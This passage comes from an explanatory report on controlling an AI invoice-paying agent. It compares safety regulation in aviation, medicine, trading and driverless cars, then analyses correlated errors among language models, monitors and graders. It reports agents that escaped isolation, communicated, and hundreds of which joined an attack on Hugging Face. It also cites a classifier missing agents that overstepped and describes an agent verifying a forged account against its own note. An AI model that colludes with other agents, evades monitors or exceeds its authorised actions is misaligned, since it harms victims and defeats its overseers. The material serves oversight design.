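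Parts of this approach may change. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. The policy on common-cause failures is guidance for applying such rules, so revising them could change the policy even without a new technical finding.

### Medical devices: the worst injury sets the work

Under the 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, manufacturers also assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. They then assess what injury could follow, after allowing for protections outside the software.

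| Class | Worst result after outside protections | Main additional work |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Planning, requirements, system tests and a process for handling problems |
| B | An unacceptable risk of non-serious injury | A documented architecture and checks on individual units |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | A detailed design for each unit |

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows why protections outside the software matter. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses. The Therac-25's designers had replaced those interlocks with software.

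A protection can also be a clinical procedure, such as a nurse checking a dose. That creates the same weakness as on the 737 MAX, since a manufacturer can get a lower class by assuming that someone will notice a failure in time. The class also depends on the manufacturer's own list of hazards. Like DO-178C, the standard specifies how to develop software but doesn't establish how often it will fail.

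IEC 62304 calls components that manufacturers buy in without adequate development records *software of unknown provenance*. A language model from an outside supplier would fit this category well. For the higher safety classes, the manufacturer must specify what the component has to do and review any list of known faults that its supplier publishes. This is practical for an operating system, because its suppliers publish numbered bugs. A language model's supplier can describe the model's typical mistakes but can't list the particular invoices the model will misread.

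### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Under US law, a manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for a program that can improve whenever its maker retrains it on new data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

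Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer's plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

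Suppose a program looks for bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from a new type of machine if the new version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a separate set of scans. If the new version fails the test, hospitals keep the old one. The plan couldn't allow the program to become a tumour detector, because the program must stay within its intended use.

The plan controls change much better than approving one version and hoping that later ones are similar. But a manufacturer can pass a fixed test by luck if it tests enough versions. If each inadequate version has an independent 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tests ten, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The plan therefore needs to limit repeated attempts or correct for them.

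### Where a language-model agent doesn't fit

All three methods depend, to different degrees, on engineers being able to write down what the software should do, tell which version is running, and connect its behaviour to a design they understand.

| | Aircraft | Nuclear | Medical | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Detailed requirements for each function | Defined safety functions and accidents | Software requirements, plus pass marks for planned changes | Clear limits, but no complete rule for a correct payment |
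| Version | Engineers assess every modification | Test results count only if they represent the installed system | Changes need review or an authorised plan | The supplier may replace the model every few months |
| Code | Developers trace it to requirements | Engineers must know enough to show that the backup differs | Developers document the design in more detail for higher classes | Engineers can trace the surrounding program, but not the model's decisions |

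The assumption that the version is fixed is the easiest to restore. The company can ask its supplier for a specific version of the model and refuse automatic upgrades, which works until the supplier withdraws that version. An in-house plan like the FDA's could then allow a replacement that passes tests on old invoices and forged emails, with the same tools and payment limits.

Traceability is much harder to restore. In a conventional program, an engineer can point to the line that rejects an unconfirmed account. A language model has no such line, because its decision comes from calculations across billions of weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because processing a single invoice may run nearly all of the program that performs the calculations, whether the model pays the right supplier or a thief. This is one reason Europe's aviation regulator has proposed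 separate rules for AI.

The lack of a complete specification is the most serious problem. The company can write "pay only what the company owes", but nobody can turn that into complete requirements for every email a supplier might send. Without those requirements, developers can't show that the agent does what it should and nothing else. A hazard class is still useful because it depends on the possible harm, but the work normally required for that class would leave much of the agent's behaviour unchecked.

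The NRC's method is the easiest to adapt because it doesn't require anyone to prove that the complex software is correct. The company's worst-loss calculation already works this way, since it counts only the limits that the payment system enforces. The method still requires a defined list of consequences. That is feasible for payments, which have an amount and a destination, but less so for free-form emails, which could reveal almost anything the agent has read.

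The checks that remain can meet the older standards. The payment system's release rule has three yes-or-no conditions, which make eight combinations, so the company can test them all and trace each one to a requirement. The company also has to show that the information behind those conditions is right. If the agent itself can mark an account as confirmed, the system can still pay the thief even though the rule passes all eight tests.

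## How regulators limit and watch software already in use

Some faults appear only after a program has been approved and people have started to rely on it. Regulators of share trading, cars and aircraft therefore keep some control over software in use. They require limits that a faulty program can't exceed and reports when something goes wrong. They also hold a particular firm responsible for the program and, in the worst cases, stop every copy of it at once.

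Trading programs are probably the closest precedent for the invoice agent, since they also commit a firm's money in many small steps without prior human approval.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. While handling 212 small customer orders, one of its programs sent millions of orders to the market and bought or sold more than 397 million shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, traces the cause back nine years in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

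1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers that sent orders to exchanges.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth.
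5. On 1 August orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, so at an even pace it would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem, didn't show them the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

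Knight first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but the flag then started Power Peg on those as well. Reverting to an earlier version is a standard response to a bad update, but here the earlier version contained the fault.

Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some people paid more than they otherwise would have and others paid less. The invoice company's worst-loss calculation would leave out this kind of harm because it counts only the company's own money.

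### Checking every order before it leaves

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold
- block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones
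- keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions
- review the controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply

The third duty ended some brokers' practice of letting customers' computers trade in the broker's name without checking the orders first. A customer whose program has gone wrong may also have set its limits wrongly, so the broker needs limits that the customer can't change. For the same reason, the invoice company puts its caps in the payment system and denies the agent access to them.

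Where a check is placed matters as much as who controls it. Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the faulty program, but the duplicates arose inside that program, which split each order into smaller ones. The SEC found that Knight needed a control immediately before orders went to the market, such as a comparison between the orders entering the program and those leaving it. Similarly, a check on incoming invoices would miss an agent that pays a genuine invoice 20 times, but a payment system that rejects repeated references would catch it.

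The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year, so the failure is also evidence that a duty achieves little if a firm complies badly. Knight's first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after trading on leftover test data, and responded with fixes for that particular mistake. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the loss from the fault, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason to be careful.

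The rule also lets each broker choose its thresholds, as long as the controls are "reasonably designed". A low threshold stops a fault sooner but blocks genuine orders on busy days, when customers most want to trade.

The European Union's equivalent, a technical standard called RTS 6 that has applied since January 2018, is more specific about how firms should test and stop their programs. Firms must test trading algorithms away from the live market and introduce them with preset limits, such as how many orders they can place and which exchanges they can use. Once a year, firms must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A similar test might not have prepared Waymo's remote assistants for the San Francisco blackout, when requests rose far above their usual level.

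RTS 6 also requires a throttle that switches off a trading strategy after it has run a preset number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle downstream of Power Peg would probably have stopped it early, even if no one knew what was wrong. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

The last resort is a *kill switch*, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. It can't reverse executed trades, so it would have helped Knight little unless someone had pressed it early. It can also create a loss. For example, a firm might buy shares and plan to sell a matching contract to protect itself against a fall in prices. If the switch cancels the sale after the firm has bought the shares, the firm is left unprotected.

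### Halting the whole market

A firm's own limits can't prevent losses that come from many firms' programs acting together. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9% during the day, with most of the fall happening within minutes. Prices started to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in the main stock index future for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

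US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. If the fall reaches 20%, trading ends for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in a single stock if its price stays at the edge of a moving band. These rules depend only on prices, so they work even if nobody knows which programs are responsible or whether any of them is faulty. They limit how far prices can fall before people have time to think, but they don't limit any one firm's losses. The market as a whole barely moved during Knight's failure, so it would not have triggered a market-wide halt.

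A halt can also cause the panic it is meant to contain. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full stop at 7%. On 7 January, the fourth trading day under the new rules, the market passed both thresholds and closed within half an hour of opening. The thresholds were so close together that the pause led investors to rush to sell before the next halt could trap them. The authorities suspended the rules that evening. In the US, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds on 24 August 2015 made funds hard to value, because some of the shares they held weren't trading.

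A bank could do a similar job for invoice agents. If dozens of companies started paying the same recently opened account on the same morning, the bank could hold those payments even if each company's agent was within its limits. No single company's monitor has the data to detect that pattern.

### The UN's rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle standards adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, as in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

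Neither regulation takes effect everywhere at once. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules would come into force in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. The global regulation needs a separate decision in each country, as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

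The central document is the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as the centre of gravity of the draft that governments later adopted with amendments. The manufacturer has to set out the hazards it found, how it dealt with them, and why the remaining risk isn't unreasonable. The other duties supply the evidence or keep it up to date:

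| Duty | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety management | Run processes for safety from development until after deployment, with periodic internal and independent external audits |
| Operational design domain | State the places, roads, weather, lighting and traffic in which the system can drive |
| Fallback | Bring the vehicle to a safer state, such as a controlled stop, if it can't safely continue |
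| Testing | Combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that the simulation is credible |
| Data recording | Store when the system was driving, when it left its domain and how it responded, with more detail around a collision |
| Monitoring in service | Watch vehicles in use, investigate what goes wrong and report it to the authorities |

According to the consumer group Consumer Reports (2026), the draft requires three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on both critical and significant occurrences, and periodic reports on wider trends. This lets a regulator hear about a serious crash before the manufacturer has finished investigating it, and learn later about small problems that matter only because they recur.

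The rules contain few fixed pass marks. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to a summary of the forum's March session in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In its existing rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Union reasoned that the systems are too complex to assess by tests alone. A manufacturer could tune a car to pass 50 known scenarios on a track, and the results would reveal little about how it handles others. A simple road test for deadly crashes would not work either, because by Kalra and Paddock's figure it would require 275 million miles without a death.

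The drawback is that the rules require the system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" but don't say how to measure such a driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported adopting the global regulation but complained that this standard has no defined baseline. Consumer Reports, which usually wants stricter rules than carmakers do, made much the same complaint. It also warned that, without independent review, a safety case could become just the manufacturer's own assurance that its cars are safe. This danger is greater in the United States, where no authority has to approve a car before sale.

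Both objections seem right, and the wording also has gaps. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, according to a working paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Better measures may come from driving data. The European Commission tested indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes and found that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well (a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But those data come from human drivers, and a driverless car's accidents may begin quite differently.

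Governments are already discussing amendments. The UK has suggested requirements for cars that rely on remote help and don't get it, as happened in San Francisco. Japan wants to examine systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. An invoice agent built on a language model presents the same difficulty. Its company can record every payment and email but may still be unable to tell why the agent treated a forged email as genuine.

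### Recalling 3,067 cars without moving them

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 driverless cars because their software could let them pass stopped school buses. Waymo had already sent new software to the whole fleet by 17 November, so the recall formally recorded a completed repair, and no one had to bring a car to a garage.

Updating every car was much easier than making sure that the update worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, at least five of them in November after Waymo had reported updating its software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but the cars kept running. The recall changed the cars' software, but safe decisions still depended partly on remote assistants. In January 2026, after the recall, a remote assistant's wrong answer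 sent a car past a school bus in Austin.

The case also shows a limit of compulsory reports. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, the most serious within five days under a 2025 amendment, but its order covers only crashes, so it doesn't apply when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its investigation after a video from Atlanta, and much of the later evidence came from the Austin school district. Consumer Reports wants companies to report more than crashes, including whether a car left its domain or received remote help, and how many miles the fleet drove. Without the mileage, a regulator can't tell whether 19 incidents reflect a dangerous system or a very large fleet.

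A broader duty can produce many trivial reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the UN draft's threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing because of minor damage to a sensor. Manufacturers would also have to report some events twice, under national and UN rules. These are real drawbacks, but the school bus example is a good reason to accept some of them. The invoice company would miss similar problems if it recorded only lost money and not the times its payment system stopped the agent from paying an unconfirmed account.

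### Repairing 6,000 aircraft in a weekend

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the aircraft's flight-control computers if that computer ran a recent software version.

On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an *emergency airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to correct a dangerous fault. It warned that in the worst case the fault could move an aircraft's control surfaces sharply enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Airlines had to fix the computers before the next flight after the directive took effect, although they could make a few flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The order affected about 6,000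 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service.

Most of the aircraft needed the previous software version reloaded, which took two to three hours. Some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the repair.

This was very fast, and it worked because airlines knew which software each aircraft was running, mechanics had a procedure for changing it, and Airbus had an earlier version with a record of safe use. Knight's attempt to return to its old version failed because that version still contained dangerous code and the company had no written procedure for such an emergency. A company that might need to return its invoice agent to last month's model should keep access to that model and test the change in advance with the current tools and instructions.

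Stop time includes the time taken to find a fault as well as the time taken to repair it. Thousands of aircraft kept flying with the fault during the four weeks between the JetBlue flight and the directive, while investigators looked for the cause. The halt also did harm. It fell on one of the busiest travel weekends of the year in the United States, and airlines elsewhere cancelled flights. The Colombian airline Avianca, which said over 70% of its fleet was affected, stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December. Regulators judged that a few days of disruption were better than a small chance of losing an aircraft full of people. The decision would have been harder if the repair had taken months.

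### Who could stop every invoice agent

Suppose thousands of companies use invoice agents built on the same language model, and an update causes the model to accept certain forged emails as genuine. The safeguards used in trading and transport have fairly direct equivalents for such agents, though each has a drawback.

| Safeguard | Invoice agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits outside the program | Each company's payment system enforces the caps | Clerks must deal with good payments that the caps block |
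| Compulsory reports | Companies report wrong payments and blocked attempts to the model's supplier | Reporting takes time, and trivial cases can hide serious ones |
| A named responsible party | One firm must investigate the fault and repair it | That firm may depend on information that another firm holds |
| Power to stop the fleet | The supplier can withdraw the faulty version everywhere | Every company loses its agent at the same moment |

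Responsibility is easier to assign for a car than for an agent. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that recorded data can show whether the automated system was driving when an accident happened. If it was, the legally liable party is the manufacturer or, in Great Britain, a firm the law calls the authorised self-driving entity. An agent that pays invoices may combine one firm's model, another's software and access rights granted by a third. If a payment is wrong, the record of it won't show which firm was at fault.

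Vehicle regulators have started to face the same problem. The UK has considered whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle that uses it. According to its working paper, this should avoid repeated assessments, but suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. For an agent, a contract could name the firm that must act on a fault and require the other firms to give it the logs. The company using the agent would still be responsible to outside parties, such as vendors it failed to pay.

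Withdrawing a model would also force every company that uses it onto its fallback on the same day, and a fallback that works when one company's agent fails could break down when they all stop. The invoice company's two clerks would need five days to clear one day's backlog, if nothing else went wrong. The company might plan to hire temporary staff, but so would thousands of others, and there wouldn't be enough experienced clerks for all of them.

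Stopping only the affected part of a system does less damage than stopping all of it. If the fault involves only changed bank details, each company could hold the eight invoices a day from suppliers that have just changed banks and keep paying the other 792. But someone has to know what is wrong first. Knight's staff were still looking for the cause while their program sent millions of orders, and until they found it, the only safe choice was to disconnect the whole system.

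## Errors that occur together

If an update makes one company's invoice agent accept forged emails, it will probably have the same effect on every other agent that uses the model, and perhaps on the monitor that should have caught the mistake. The fourth premise in the case for unconfirmed action is that the agent, its monitor and other agents don't fail together often enough to void the loss estimate. Errors can occur together in four situations:

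- Copies of one model make the same mistake on the same invoice.
- Models from different suppliers find the same invoices difficult.
- A monitor misses the particular errors that its agent makes.
- An early mistake in a run leads to more mistakes in later steps.

Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program.

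### Why separately written programs fail together

In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If each program fails on one in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, a given pair should fail together on one in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why this is too optimistic. For each input, let θ be the share of possible programs that would fail on it. If p is the average of θ over all the inputs met in use and σ² is its variance, two programs chosen at random both fail with probability

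P(both fail) = p² + σ²

Independence predicts p² alone, which is correct only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often, even though their authors never spoke. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard:

| Inputs | Share | Chance that one program fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
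| All | 100% | 0.00599 | 0.0025 |

Both programs fail on about 2,500 inputs in a million, roughly 70 times the 36 or so expected if they failed independently. Nearly all of these shared failures are on hard inputs.

Voting doesn't help much here either. On a hard input each program has an even chance of failing, so a majority is wrong half the time, whether three programs vote or 1,001. The overall failure rate never falls below 0.5%, compared with 0.6% for a single program. Eckhardt and Lee show that if more than half of all programs would fail on an input, adding programs makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

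Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they tried several made-up distributions. In a milder one, no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. A vote among five programs then reduced failures about 100-fold, but the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends an experiment published in 1986, in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements. The experimenters ran each version on a million realistic inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But the versions failed together too often for their failures to be plausibly independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

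Different faults in unrelated parts of the code sometimes caused failures on the same inputs. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that overlapped with those of a student who had none.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual methods and too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available, and that the critics had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. This is one side's account of the dispute, but a later NASA-led experiment supports it. That team, which included one of the critics, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis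 that the programs failed independently.

Using separate versions still made the system much more reliable. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes, a majority of the three failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than a single program. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.0000015, so assuming independence understated the failure rate by a factor of more than 20.

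### Copies of one model

Running the same language model several times is much cheaper than hiring several teams. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested how much repeated runs help, using 2.5 million answers from 15 models. The questions asked for rough estimates of quantities, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

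On any one question, the copies' random deviations were unrelated. But every copy also shared the model's typical error on that question, so across all questions the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906. By the design-effect formula, thirty copies are then worth

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

independent estimates. Combining thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7% for the median model. Independent answers with no shared error would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

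Discussion made the copies agree without making them much more accurate. After three rounds, disagreement within teams of five had fallen by 93%, while the error they shared had barely changed. Making the models' answers more random changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. If the invoice company has three copies of its agent discuss a suspicious email, they will probably agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that the email is genuine.

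A single model can also make the same mistake consistently. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, without giving it the passages that contained the answers. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

GPT-4o is now old, and Fortuna and Bertalanič used small models with extended reasoning switched off, so current models may behave differently. Repetition works better when a model's errors vary between attempts. It reduced one model's error by 21.7% on a set of 15 questions about how many objects a container held. A second attempt may help an agent that sometimes misreads a blurred scan, but it won't help much if the agent accepts a certain forgery every time.

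### Different models

A model from another supplier should give a better second opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. It compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, since good models naturally agree on right answers.

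On the leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

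*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from two models' accuracy. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch those that remain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

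The models in the two 2025 studies date from 2024 or earlier, as does GPT-4o. The most useful newer evidence is in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

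A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If the models had made errors independently, at their average accuracy of about 75%, the majority would have been right roughly 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

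Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models can choose the same one without being especially similar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. It tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and still found more shared errors than chance would produce.

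Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would share fewer errors. They measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions together, which indicates how much structure the texts share. After they corrected for the characters each model uses most, the pairs with the least shared structure scored 0.086 for shared errors, compared with 0.167 for those with the most. The score barely varied with how much the answers differed in meaning. A company could therefore compare possible monitors without access to their internals, although Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

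Mistakes in the tests may inflate all these figures. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. In the Colombian test, some of the hardest questions depended on documents the models hadn't received. But faulty questions probably don't explain most of the overlap. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 5.5% of their questions with suspect answers, the models' average error per question changed by only 5.3%.

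### An agent and its monitor

Eckhardt and Lee's formula has a close equivalent for two components of different kinds. If the agent errs with probability a and the monitor misses a wrong payment with probability m, a wrong payment gets through with probability

P(undetected error) = a × m + covariance

The covariance is positive if the invoices that mislead the agent also tend to mislead the monitor. It can also be negative, since Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs, in which case the pair does better than independence predicts. The ideal monitor for the invoice agent would be unreliable only on invoices that the agent handles reliably.

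Suppose the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, and the monitor misses 5% of the errors that staff wrote to test it. In 10,000 payments, the company expects 100 errors, five of them undetected. If the monitor misses 60% of the errors this agent actually makes, 60 go undetected. At 800 payments a day, that is 24 undetected errors in a five-day week instead of two.

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) ran eight model-based text-screening classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts. On a given prompt, their answers were nearly independent, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.15. Across all the prompts, the correlations reached 0.69, because the same prompts were hard for several classifiers. Repeated tests on a single input, such as a forged invoice, could therefore make an agent and its monitor look independent when they aren't.

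Models that grade other models have a related weakness. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the grader compared other models' answers with its own, so it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A monitor that calculates each payment itself and compares the result with the agent's would have the same problem.

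Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The study covered only 2024-era models judging exam answers, so the 60% miss rate for the payment monitor remains an assumption.

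The company can replace that assumption by measuring how many of the agent's errors the monitor misses. If clerks check 20,000 payments during a trial and the agent gets 1% wrong, they'll find about 200 real errors to show the monitor. Even 20 would be enough to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 60%. An agent that rarely errs would take longer to produce them, but the company could run it on old or forged invoices until it had enough errors.

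Errors that staff write are a poor substitute for the agent's own, because the monitor may catch them more easily. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code missed 11% of planted dangerous commands and 17% of real cases in which agents had overstepped. This difference is consistent with planted errors being easier to catch, but with only 52 real cases it could be due to chance. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes a way to audit how much models that act as judges depend on each other.

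### Successive steps of one run

Errors can also be correlated within a single agent's run. Suppose the invoice agent takes ten steps to handle an invoice and gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, about 10% of runs contain a mistake. If they always occur together, only 1% of runs go wrong, but every step in those runs is wrong. Correlation within a run can therefore make failures rarer but harder to catch, because the agent's later checks fail along with its first decision.

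For example, the agent might read a forged email and write a note that the supplier has confirmed its new account. Three steps later, before releasing the payment, it checks whether anyone has confirmed the account and finds its own note. The second check adds nothing because it relies on the first mistake.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern in a model's errors across questions when it answered each question independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or a prompt with the same worked examples. The steps of an agent's run share much more, since each uses the same instructions and the results of earlier steps. But Ali tested separate exam questions, so this is only indirect evidence about agents, and the effect on a long run may be larger or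 smaller.

Asking the agent to reconsider doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Fortuna and Bertalanič's models revised their estimates after seeing only their own previous answers, their error, typically about two orders of magnitude, fell by only about 0.03. A check should instead start from the original records, without the agent's notes or conclusions. For example, the monitor could look up the supplier's old phone number rather than read the agent's summary of the email thread.

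### One fault in 500 firms

The invoice company's worst loss over three hours is €600,000. If 500 firms use the same agent with the same limits, and one fault affects them all at once, the total is

500 × €600,000 = €300 million

If each of 500 firms has a 1% chance of such a fault in any year, and each fault loses €600,000, the firms together lose an average of €3 million a year, whether or not the faults are connected. If the faults are independent, about five firms lose money in a typical year, and more than 15 would do so less than once in 10,000 years. If the faults all come from a shared model, no firm loses anything in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 500 do, for a total of €300 million. A bank or insurer that could easily absorb €3 million a year might not survive that. Because losses would be so rare, a long period without any would be weak evidence that the risk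 is low.

The €300 million figure is an upper limit, and a real loss would probably be much smaller, because a fraudster would have to reach all 500 firms before anyone raised the alarm and find an open order to match at each one. But email makes it easy to try the same forgery on every firm, and a faulty update could cause losses across firms without any fraud.

Firms that choose different models reduce the risk of shared errors but don't remove it. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to select the best quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the difference isn't all error, but when one model rejects a person, the others are clearly more likely to do the same.

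Agents can also fail together by influencing each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages and files, and some 700 of them joined the attack. If the agents had acted independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking, about one would have attacked. Testing a single agent couldn't have shown how many would take part once they could communicate.

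Invoice agents at different firms could also spread mistakes through ordinary email, even if they used different models. If one firm's agent tells another's that a new account is genuine, the second agent may accept the claim and repeat it to a third.

### Whether imperfect diversity is worth paying for

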